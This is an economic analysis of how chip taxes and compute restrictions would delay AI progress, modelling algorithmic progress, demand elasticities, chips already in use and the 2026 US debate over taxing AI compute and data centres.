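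The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030 and extends the final year's growth rate beyond it. It assumes that computation per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Compute would then follow its old trend until about 2028 before slowing. AI agents would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had stayed on its old trend. The delay in reaching 80 per cent reliability would be seven years.

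The same framework gives an estimate of about 3.5x a year for algorithmic progress, including gains from post-training. The 95 per cent interval is about 2x to 37x, so the close match with earlier estimates of around 3x may be partly luck.

### The delays when algorithms depend on compute

Suppose a policy halves the growth rates of C and X in the illustrative case. The growth rate of A eventually halves too, and effective compute grows 3.5x a year instead of 12x. A 1,000-fold increase then takes 5.56 years instead of 2.78, a delay of 33 months. If algorithmic progress did not depend on compute, the delay would be 13 months. A policy that acts only on chips therefore slows the growth of effective compute as much as separate policies that halve the growth of both factors.

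Those 33 months are an upper limit, because algorithmic progress slows gradually. On the day the policy starts, researchers have as much experiment compute as before, and the shortfall grows from there. With λ = 1, the equation gives 5.1 years to the target, a delay of about 28 months. With a smaller λ, algorithmic progress adjusts more slowly and the delay is somewhat shorter.

A one-time cut, by contrast, slows algorithmic progress only temporarily. If C and X both fall by a factor of k and then grow as before, the growth rate of A immediately falls by a factor of k^λ. But slower progress leaves more of the easy ideas unused, so the growth rate recovers. If C and X both halve and λ = 1, algorithmic progress drops from 3x a year to 1.7x, recovers to 2.4x after one year, and then approaches 3x again.

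The recovery restores the growth rate but not the lost ground. On the long-run path, A^β rises in proportion to X^λ, so A ends up lower by a factor of k^(λ/β). Effective compute, which also contains the cut in C, ends up lower by a factor of k^(1 + λ/β). Dividing the logarithm of this loss by the growth rate of E gives the delay:

delay = (1 + λ/β) × ln k / g_E = ln k / g_C

The last step works because g_E is itself (1 + λ/β) × g_C. Halving C and X therefore causes a delay of 0.693 / 1.386 = 0.5 years, or six months instead of 3.3 months. Compute determines the timing of everything in this model, and a halving puts compute six months behind. Readers can therefore take the delay directly from a chart of chip supply, which would be a mistake if the factors were independent.

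Most of the extra delay comes early. With λ = 1, the delay is already 5.5 months for a tenfold increase in effective compute, and it is almost exactly six months for a 1,000-fold increase. A single 99 per cent cut would cause a delay of 40 months instead of 22.

### Adding researchers

Researchers also matter, and a chip tax doesn't remove them. An appendix to the forecast replaces X in the research equation with X^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labour and α is its weight. The long-run growth rate becomes

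g_A = (λ/β) × ((1 − α) × g_X + α × g_L)

A chip policy now slows only the part of algorithmic progress that comes from X. The table compares three versions of the illustrative case, ignoring the period of adjustment.

| Source of the 3x growth in A | Delay from halving C and X once | Delay to 1,000x from halving their growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on compute | 3.3 months | 13 months |
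| Half experiment compute, half researchers | 4.7 months | 21 months |
| Experiment compute only | 6.0 months | 33 months |

The appendix takes α as 0.67 and λ/β as 0.95, both estimated for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6x a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Researchers have twice the weight of experiment compute, but they contribute less than half of the growth in A because their number grows much more slowly. If investors spend less on AI, companies will also hire fewer researchers, and the reduction could reach 50 per cent.

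The middle row closely matches the delays in the earlier table for scale-dependent methods with s = 0.4. In that table, A rises with compute because larger runs get more from the same methods, while here it rises because larger experiment budgets yield more methods. Historical data barely distinguish these explanations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates of the returns to research come from a period of rapid compute growth, so they may credit research with gains that only larger training runs made possible. Adding the two full delays together could therefore count some of the same gain twice.

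### What past innovations cost

If experiment compute limits research, the ideas behind today's models should have taken a lot of compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) collected 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (Matthew Barnett, whose post started the forum exchange, is a different person.) For each innovation, Peter Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware that ran them.

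Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation in total. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers did not have to train whole models to check the result. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but required hardware about as fast as 50 H100 chips.

Barnett then checked the innovations against various compute caps. Limiting each project to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or the speed of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries. He also thinks his method overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers could have used less compute or run their hardware for longer.

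Other features of the method make caps look weaker than they are. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often spend much more compute checking that an idea still works at scale. The list leaves out secret methods and everything after pretraining. It also counts the transformer as one innovation among 36, although it accounts for much of the total efficiency gain. Josephson, whose team looked at the largest advances, concluded that developing and validating them took large amounts of compute.

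The transformer shows why these conclusions differ. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips from 2016. A GPT-2-sized cap would have easily allowed that. But together the experiments used about 20 times as much compute as the MIT paper's trend gives for a single leading training run in 2017, so a cap set by that year's standards could have stopped them.

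Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the total compute used to develop each one also grew 2.5x a year (95 per cent interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1x a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and a fixed cap on compute will exclude more ideas every year. The growth could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, or that researchers run larger experiments simply because they have the chips. The experiments grew more slowly than the leading training runs, which suggests that researchers did not need to test every idea at full scale.

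### Whether researchers can make up for missing experiments

The equation with X^(1−α) × L^α assumes an intermediate answer to this question. A more general version adds a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and with a fixed supply of chips an unlimited number of researchers can raise research output only up to a ceiling.

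Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies raise compute per employee by more than 1 per cent when the price of compute falls 1 per cent relative to wages, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

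In a second version of the estimate, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. Each such experiment became more expensive over time, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimated σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

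The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the research compute is mostly a guess. Whitfill and Wu assumed, from one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also contradicts Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments.

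A chip tax also has different effects in the two versions. In the second, research depends on X divided by C, so a policy that halves both leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. Algorithms then improve as fast as before, and the delay is again 3.3 months. It would be longer only if developers kept their final runs at full size by taking chips from research. So even if research can't be done without experiments, a general chip shortage may not slow it.

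Davidson expects researchers to have considerable room to adapt. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he argues that labour can probably replace compute in AI research more easily than economists have found one input can replace another in other fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways researchers could do this: extrapolating better from small experiments, running each experiment more efficiently with better software, choosing approaches that need less compute, or looking for improvements that need no experiments at all. These adaptations would take time to develop, but they would shorten the delay caused by a cut in X.

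### When AI does the research

Until recently, chips ran the experiments and people did the thinking. As AI systems take over research, chips supply the thinking too, and better algorithms let the same chips do more of it. In the simplest model, research input is A × X:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (A × X)^λ

Better algorithms slow research by leaving harder ideas to find, but they also speed it up by increasing the amount of research a chip can do. With X fixed, growth in A slows if λ is less than β, stays constant if they are equal, and accelerates if λ is greater.

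In all three cases, halving X divides the speed of progress by 2^λ at every level of A, so reaching any target takes 2^λ times as long. Progress that would have taken two years takes four if λ = 1 and 2.8 if λ = 0.5. A cut to the level of X here has the effect of a slope change, because the delay grows with the distance to the target.

The stretch doesn't depend on the disputed value of σ. If AI systems do all the research, the same chips run both the experiments and the researchers, so halving the supply of chips halves both inputs. In the standard functions, including the first one Whitfill and Wu used, this halves research input for any σ. However, σ affects whether progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If the inputs are substitutes, acceleration requires λ to be greater than β. If they are complements, it requires ideas to become easier to find as A rises, which Whitfill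 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A one-time cut in compute has a lasting effect on the speed of progress only if something also holds compute constant afterwards. If X keeps growing 4x a year after being halved, the delay in reaching any level of A never exceeds six months, even when AI does all the research. With λ = 1, progress that would have taken three months takes 5.2 months, and progress that would have taken a year takes 16.8 months.

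People still do part of the work, which weakens the effect further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI helps research: it gets more out of each unit of compute, and it leaves fewer tasks that only humans can do. The product A × X includes only the first. A chip shortage doesn't reduce what people contribute, so while they still do some of the tasks, halving X slows research by less than a factor of 2^λ.

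Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loop could sustain acceleration without more chips or researchers only if each extra point on the ECI raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The second figure has been rising lately, and both numbers are rough.

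### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far automation has gone comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

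The estimate is sensitive to the analysis. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team treats the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4x. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind that conclusion is among the redacted parts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.)

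METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. In the illustrative case, doubling the growth of effective compute while C keeps growing 4x a year would require g_A to be 3.3 times its previous value. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and allows for a range of two to three times. Labour is only one input to algorithms, so it would have to increase by even more. If labour and experiment compute each have an exponent of 0.5, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

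Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition. Under it, an AI provides a fourfold uplift if it is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for every one. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports are weak evidence, and small uplifts mostly do not carry over to overall progress. An earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6x and the speed-up in AI progress at only 1.15x to 1.2x.

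METR ruled out training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become much more productive. He uses a Redwood Research model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic scaled up its research compute in step with the AI uplift, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli assumes this increase in compute rather than measuring it, but he concludes that the argument strengthens the case for rules restricting research compute.

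With these exponents, halving X alone would slow software progress by 27 per cent. If AI systems did nearly all the research and the shortage also halved the number of AI systems the company could run, the slowdown would be 50 per cent. Automation therefore makes research faster but also more sensitive to the supply of chips.

The doubling is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, because Anthropic's chips and staff both kept growing during the period. It is harder to reconcile with the forecast of month-long tasks in 2033, which treats research labour as unimportant and holds only until AI research can accelerate on its own. If AI has caused most of the doubling, the 2033 date is probably too late, at least for the leading companies. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, a forecast based on compute could still work,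 but it would have to track X separately from C.

### How better algorithms affect spending on compute

Algorithmic progress also affects how much compute companies buy. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that they would buy more, for two reasons. Better methods make a large training run more valuable, because the same compute produces a more capable model. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use more of them in place of other things, including human work.

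Defenders of this view often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI thinks the analogy proves little, since greater efficiency usually reduces consumption in energy markets. The effect of cheaper AI on spending depends on how readily AI replaces other goods and services. If it does so readily enough, a fall in its cost raises the share of income that people spend on it.

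Spending has so far risen along with efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost 10 billion dollars between July and September 2026, compared with 433 million for the whole of 2023. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how revenue pays for this. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in 2026. These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, since investors might have spent as much because of larger training runs alone.

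If better algorithms do raise spending, a policy that slows one factor also slows the other, which slows the first a little more. Suppose each unit of g_A adds 0.25 to g_C (an invented figure) and each unit of g_C adds 0.4 to g_A, roughly as in the half-and-half case above. A tax that directly removes 0.1 from g_C also removes 0.04 from g_A, which removes another 0.01 from g_C, and so on. The total loss in g_C is 0.1 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.111, about 11 per cent more than the direct effect. A policy that directly slowed only algorithmic research would also reduce chip purchases.

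This link could reverse, so that more efficient algorithms reduce spending on chips. US spending on computing infrastructure rose to about 1 per cent of national income by 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks AI spending could follow the same course if AI stalls at something like today's chatbots, since people who already have a good one gain little from a second. In that case, a policy that slowed algorithmic progress would make C higher than it would otherwise have been.

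## What a compute tax does to the growth curve

The claim that a 100% surtax on chips would delay AGI by only months is based on a one-time change in which chips cost twice as much and developers buy half as many. The delay could be longer or shorter because sellers may not pass on the whole tax, developers may cut their purchases by more or less than half, and they can keep using the chips they already own. The tax could also make the growth curve less steep, depending on how it affects investment and research on better chips.

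### From tax rate to delay

Let τ be the tax as a fraction of the seller's price, so τ = 1 for a 100% tax. If sellers pass all of it on, the buyer's price rises by a factor of 1 + τ. The price elasticity of demand (ε) is the percentage by which purchases fall for each one per cent rise in price. If it is the same at every price, purchases fall by a factor of

k = (1 + τ)^ε

When hardware and algorithms are independent, a one-time cut by a factor of k causes a delay of ln k / g_E. For the tax, therefore,

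delay = ε × ln(1 + τ) / g_E

A developer with a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, developers respond to a 100% tax by spending 41% more in total, including the tax, perhaps because they are unwilling to fall behind their rivals. If it is 2, they halve their total spending. The table shows the effect of this tax in the illustrative case, where C grows 4x a year and A grows 3x. Its last column assumes that experiment compute drives all algorithmic progress, so the tax slows research too.

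| Elasticity | Purchases, compared with no tax | Delay if A does not depend on compute | Delay with full research feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.7 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 50% | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 25% | 6.7 months | 12 months |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the chip price, so at unit elasticity, doubling the delay from 3.3 to 6.7 months takes a 300% tax. Someone in the LessWrong thread asked what tax rate would delay AI progress by a year. Effective compute grows 12x a year, so chip prices would have to rise 12-fold, which takes a 1,100% tax. With full research feedback, a 300% tax would be enough for a one-year delay.

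### Who ends up paying

Chips are only part of the cost of compute, which also includes buildings, power and cooling. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA, a computer industry association that opposes such tariffs, calculates that a 25% US tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building data centres. This implies that chips and servers make up about 62% of the construction cost. A 100% tax on them would then raise that cost by 62%, and at unit elasticity the delay would be 2.3 months instead of 3.3. Counting electricity and staff would shorten the delay further.

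Sellers may absorb some of the tax. In a competitive market, this depends on the elasticity of supply (η), the percentage by which sellers cut output for each one per cent fall in the price they keep. Setting supply equal to demand gives

k = (1 + τ)^(ε × η / (ε + η))

If both elasticities are 1, a 100% tax raises the buyer's price by 41 per cent and lowers the price the seller keeps by 29 per cent. Purchases fall by 29 per cent, and the delay is 1.7 months.

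A compute tax has the same effect whether the chip seller or the buyer hands the money to the government. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling AI chips to China, which the Tax Policy Center describes as effectively an export tax. To keep the same amount from each chip, the companies would have to raise their prices by 17.6%, which would cost their customers as much as a 17.6% tax on the original price.

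Nvidia faces limited competition and has a wide margin, so it could absorb a tax, but it might choose not to. If demand has a constant elasticity above 1, a monopolist's most profitable price is a fixed multiple of its costs, so the price buyers pay rises by the full percentage of the tax. The monopolist absorbs part of the tax only if buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises.

When sellers can't change how much they produce, η is zero and k is 1. The tax then has no effect on purchases. In a competitive market, a 100% tax would halve the price that sellers keep, and the government would collect the rest. The market in 2026 looks close to this. Tunguz's *What if GPU prices double* collects statements from that year by the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia. Amazon's expected capacity to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027, and Nvidia's said that cloud GPUs were sold out.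 Both have an interest in talking up demand, but prices support their claims. Todd reports that the cost of renting computing power rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

Chip supply can adjust more over several years than it can right away. A tax that leaves chipmakers with less from each sale gives them less reason to pay for new factories, so a tax introduced during a shortage would cause little delay at first and more later.

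Buyers can also move to untaxed countries. Suppose, as an invented example, that the countries with the tax account for 70 per cent of world demand. At unit elasticity their purchases halve, and the world buys 35 per cent fewer chips, a delay of 2.1 months. If half of the lost purchases reappear in untaxed countries, the delay falls to less than a month. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the US technology policy institute ITIF, notes that companies already look to Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates for sites as US opposition to data centres grows. A government can tax the move too. The US president announced a plan of this kind in November 2026 (Deutscher 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*).

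### How strongly buyers respond

No chip tax has yet tested how AI companies respond. The United States imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips in January 2026, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions, including one for chips used in American data centres. Under that exception, computer processing units worth 143.2 billion dollars entered the country almost duty-free in the first half of the year, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The US government has been reviewing the exception. The tariff mainly affects chips bound for China, so Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) calls it an export tax. A separate set of tariffs in late November, aimed at countries accused of overproduction, also left out semiconductors and IT equipment,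 according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

There has been no real test, so the estimates come from models. CCIA predicts that ending the exception would put about 900 billion dollars of US data centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. At unit elasticity, a 15.6 per cent rise in cost cuts investment by 13.5 per cent, which is about 900 billion dollars if companies plan to spend about 6.7 trillion dollars over the five years. If they plan to spend less, the prediction implies a stronger response to the rise in cost. Investment at risk in the United States may still add to the world's computing power, later or in another country. Stan describes the association's earlier figure of 450 billion dollars as capacity that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere. Even if every country imposed the tariff, it would delay effective compute by only about three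 weeks in the illustrative case.

Trade statistics can't show how demand for compute responds to price. The number of processing units that the United States imported from Mexico fell 9 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. Taken as a response to price, this would be an elasticity below 0.1. But a server in 2025 held far more computing power than one in 2019, so the number of machines is a poor measure of the amount of compute. Rental prices rose in 2026 because demand outgrew supply, so that rise also doesn't show how buyers would behave if a tax made the same chips more expensive.

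The best measurements concern the tokens that AI companies sell. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach many companies' models through one account. Comparing prices and use across all models gave a price elasticity of only 0.55, but this understates the response to price because better models both cost more and attract more use. When the team compared companies selling the same open-source model on the same day, the estimate rose to 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

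Most of that response probably comes from customers switching to a cheaper seller, and OpenRouter's software does some of this switching automatically. A tax that raises every seller's costs would leave customers no untaxed seller to switch to, so Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic, although some very cheap models attracted so much extra use that total consumption rose.

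Demand could respond more over a longer period, because firms take time to build AI into their work. The trading firm Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* reports that token prices fell 40 per cent from the end of June 2026, and that AI spending per employee at the top 1 per cent of enterprises rose about 50 per cent in July. If nothing else had changed, these figures would mean an elasticity of about 1.8, but they cover different periods and a small group of firms.

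Longer comparisons give even higher elasticities and are even less reliable. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that the quality-adjusted price of tokens falls about 70 per cent a year. Between February 2024 and October 2026, weekly use of OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of use by the logarithmic rate at which the price fell gives an elasticity of about 3, but much of the growth must have come from new customers and from tasks that older models could not do at any price.

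Demand for chips should respond less to price than demand for tokens does. If chips make up 62 per cent of the cost of a token and nothing can replace them, a one per cent rise in chip prices raises the price of tokens by 0.62 per cent. With a token elasticity of 1.11, purchases of chips fall by 0.69 per cent. Demand for training compute is harder to judge, because developers pay for it in the hope of future revenue and watch what their rivals spend. The evidence on tokens suggests an elasticity below 1 in the short run and perhaps above 1 over several years, so the table's range of 0.5 to 2 seems reasonable.

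### Chips that buyers already own

A tax on new chips leaves the old ones running. Suppose the stock of chips would have grown 4x a year, and the tax halves purchases from the first day. With a starting stock of 1, buyers would have added 3 in the first year but add 1.5. They end the year with 2.5 instead of 4, or 62.5 per cent of the original path. After two years they have 8.5 instead of 16, or 53 per cent. If no chips wear out, the fraction after t years is

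0.5 + 0.5 × 4^(−t)

The halving therefore takes full effect gradually. In the illustrative case, the delay is 2.3 months after one year and 3.1 months after two, and continues to rise toward 3.3 months.

During this time, the level shift looks like a slope change, because the stock grows 2.5x in the first year, 3.4x in the second and 3.8x in the third. The adjustment takes longer where growth is slower. A stock that would have grown 3x a year without the tax is still at 56 per cent of its original path after two years.

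*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* distinguishes a tax on the use of chips from a tax on the stock. A tax on use applies to old chips as well, but an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep running it as long as it earns more than the electricity and the tax cost. At the high rental prices of 2026, most chips would easily earn that much. The tax would mainly reduce owners' profits at first, and would reduce compute later, when owners decided on their next purchase.

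### Taxes that keep rising

A tax can make the curve less steep if its rate keeps going up. Suppose a government wants C to grow 2x a year instead of 4x. After one year, C has to be half of what it would have been, after two years a quarter and after three years an eighth. At unit elasticity the price has to double each year relative to its untaxed path, so that

1 + τ = 2^(t/ε)

| Elasticity | Tax after one year | After two years | After three years |
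|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300% | 1,500% | 6,300% |
| 1 | 100% | 300% | 700% |
| 2 | 41% | 100% | 183% |

These rates assume that compute responds to the price immediately. If the tax affects only new purchases, at unit elasticity the schedule has to start a year earlier, with 100% on the first day and 300% after one year. Buyers who knew the schedule would rush to buy before each increase, which would raise C in the early years. At a 700% tax, untaxed chips would cost an eighth of the legal price.

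The rates are high partly because chips improve quickly. Computation per dollar grows about 1.49x a year, and a tax has to offset that growth before it raises the price of compute above its starting level. Keeping the price constant would take a tax of 49 per cent after one year, 122 per cent after two and 231 per cent after three. At unit elasticity, C would then grow 2.7x a year if it would otherwise have grown 4x.

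A fixed tax per unit of computing power would have a similar effect without any change in the law. Suppose it starts equal to the price of the chip. As chips get cheaper, the tax stays the same, so it rises to 149 per cent of the price after one year and 331 per cent after three. The total cost of a unit of computing power can never fall below the tax, however good chips become. A constant percentage tax, by contrast, leaves the price falling as fast as before. The choice between a percentage and a fixed amount is therefore a decision about the slope of AI progress, though lawmakers might not think of it that way.

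### When a constant tax changes growth

Economists make the same distinction between level effects and growth effects. A constant percentage tax can have a growth effect if the thing it taxes contributes to its own growth without diminishing returns.

Suppose AI companies buy chips only with the revenue from the chips they already have, and each chip earns the same amount however many there are. The stock of chips then grows at a continuously compounded rate equal to a chip's yearly earnings divided by its price. A 100% tax doubles the price and halves that rate, so C grows 2x a year instead of 4x for as long as the tax lasts. A constant 100% tax would then have the same effect as a tax that otherwise has to rise from 100% to 300% and then 700%.

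Suppose instead that customers' total spending on AI services grows over time but does not depend on price. With fewer chips, each one then earns more, so revenue stays on its old path, and the tax halves the stock of chips without slowing its later growth. The token elasticities, which are close to 1 or below it, fit this case better, at least in the short run. AI companies also raise money from investors and lenders, so their purchases do not depend only on current revenue. But investors care about future profits, and if the tax made them increase their funding more slowly each year, the curve would become less steep.

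A compute tax could also reduce research on chips. If buyers have a fixed budget and pay a 100% tax, half of their spending goes to the government, and chipmakers' revenue halves. If chipmakers spend a fixed share of revenue on research, their research spending halves too.

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort. This is the research equation used earlier for algorithms, with β = 0 and λ = 1, so ideas do not get harder to find. Halving research effort would permanently halve the logarithmic growth rate of price-performance, from 1.49x to 1.22x a year. In the illustrative case, C would then grow 3.3x a year, and the delay would keep increasing, from 6.5 months for a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute to 9.5 months for a 1,000,000-fold increase.

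Romer's model predicts that economic growth speeds up as the number of researchers grows. Jones objected that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950, yet growth had not sped up. When ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. A constant tax reduces the level of research once but doesn't change how fast it grows afterward, so price-performance follows a lower path but eventually improves as fast as before.

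In the illustrative case, C grows 4x a year and price-performance grows 1.49x, so spending must grow 2.7x. The logarithmic growth rate of price-performance is 0.40 times that of spending, so halving research eventually lowers price-performance by a factor of 2^0.40, or 1.32. This loss makes C fall by a factor of 2.65 instead of 2, which lengthens the delay from 3.3 months to 4.7.

Chips seem to follow Jones's model more closely. Price-performance has improved about 1.5x a year both since 2016 and in the past three years, even though sales of AI chips rose enormously. The evidence is limited, partly because new research takes years to reach the market. If Jones is right, a constant tax on chips still causes a level shift, but a larger and slower one than the simple formula gives. The shift could take many years, and price-performance would grow more slowly than before until it was complete.

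Factory construction would respond similarly. New factories take four to five years to build, so a tax today would reduce their output of chips mostly after 2030. If demand kept growing at its old rate, chipmakers would keep expanding, but from a lower level.

### The tax debate of 2026

The Reason Foundation essay *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters of AI taxes into those who hope to slow the disruption AI causes and those who want to replace revenue from taxes on work.

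Most concrete US proposals are meant to raise revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) gives the basic argument. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government would lose money if AI replaced workers, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and pay no federal corporate income tax. Only two of the 34 options tax equipment or chips directly. The others range from levies on data centres' water use to a wealth tax.

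Whether a tax slows growth depends on what it taxes. Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a one-time tax in company stock, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). That would cost shareholders a great deal but would not change the price of additional chips. A bill in the House of Representatives proposes a narrower version, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

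Data centre taxes raise the cost of compute only slightly. Senator Wyden (2026) proposed ending tax breaks for data centres and adding an excise tax on them, and wrote that this would not end their development. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Warner would stop companies writing off the full cost of AI data centres at once unless the buildings meet a high environmental standard. Virginia approved the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity but kept a much older incentive worth over a billion dollars, judging by the title of Taylor (2026), *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. Other states are repealing their sales tax exemptions, which could raise the cost of new data centres by 7 per cent or more, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). If costs rose 7 per cent worldwide, the delay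 at unit elasticity would be about ten days.

Bramwell (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and others have floated taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) support a token tax charged when a company sells the use of a model, partly because governments could enforce it with existing methods for monitoring compute. Such a tax falls on the use of AI, not on training. It would reduce the revenue that pays for training, but it would also free some of the chips that serve customers, which a laboratory could use for a larger training run.

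Some supporters do want a compute tax to slow AI down, but they usually want to slow its effect on jobs, not the arrival of more capable systems. The economist Simon Johnson, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), called taxing compute "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Faivre and Cen include risks from rapid frontier development among the harms that might justify a tax. They also argue that taxes are more practical than other rules because governments already know how to collect them and the US Congress can pass them with a simple majority.

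Critics object most to taxing compute as an input. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek distinguishes AI services sold to final consumers from investments in productive capital. He and Lee Lockwood wrote that taxing computing resources "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution", because it would slow the growth that pays for everything else. According to PYMNTS, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo made the related point that a general compute tax would also raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

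ITIF adds that the tax would do little to protect public revenue. It estimates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas the share has fallen by about 0.1 per cent a year over the past 73 years. This is a good reason to doubt that a new tax is urgent, but the past trend is a weaker guide to the future, since supporters of the tax expect AI to affect work differently from earlier machines.

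The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that the two aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks its own base. How much they conflict depends on the elasticity of demand for chips. For every 100 dollars that buyers would have spent on chips, a 100% tax with full pass-through raises 50 dollars at unit elasticity and a 300% tax raises 75, so a government could both collect more and delay AI for longer by raising the tax. At an elasticity of 2, revenue peaks at 25 dollars with a 100% tax and falls to 19 with a 300% tax, so beyond the peak a government has to give up revenue to get more delay.

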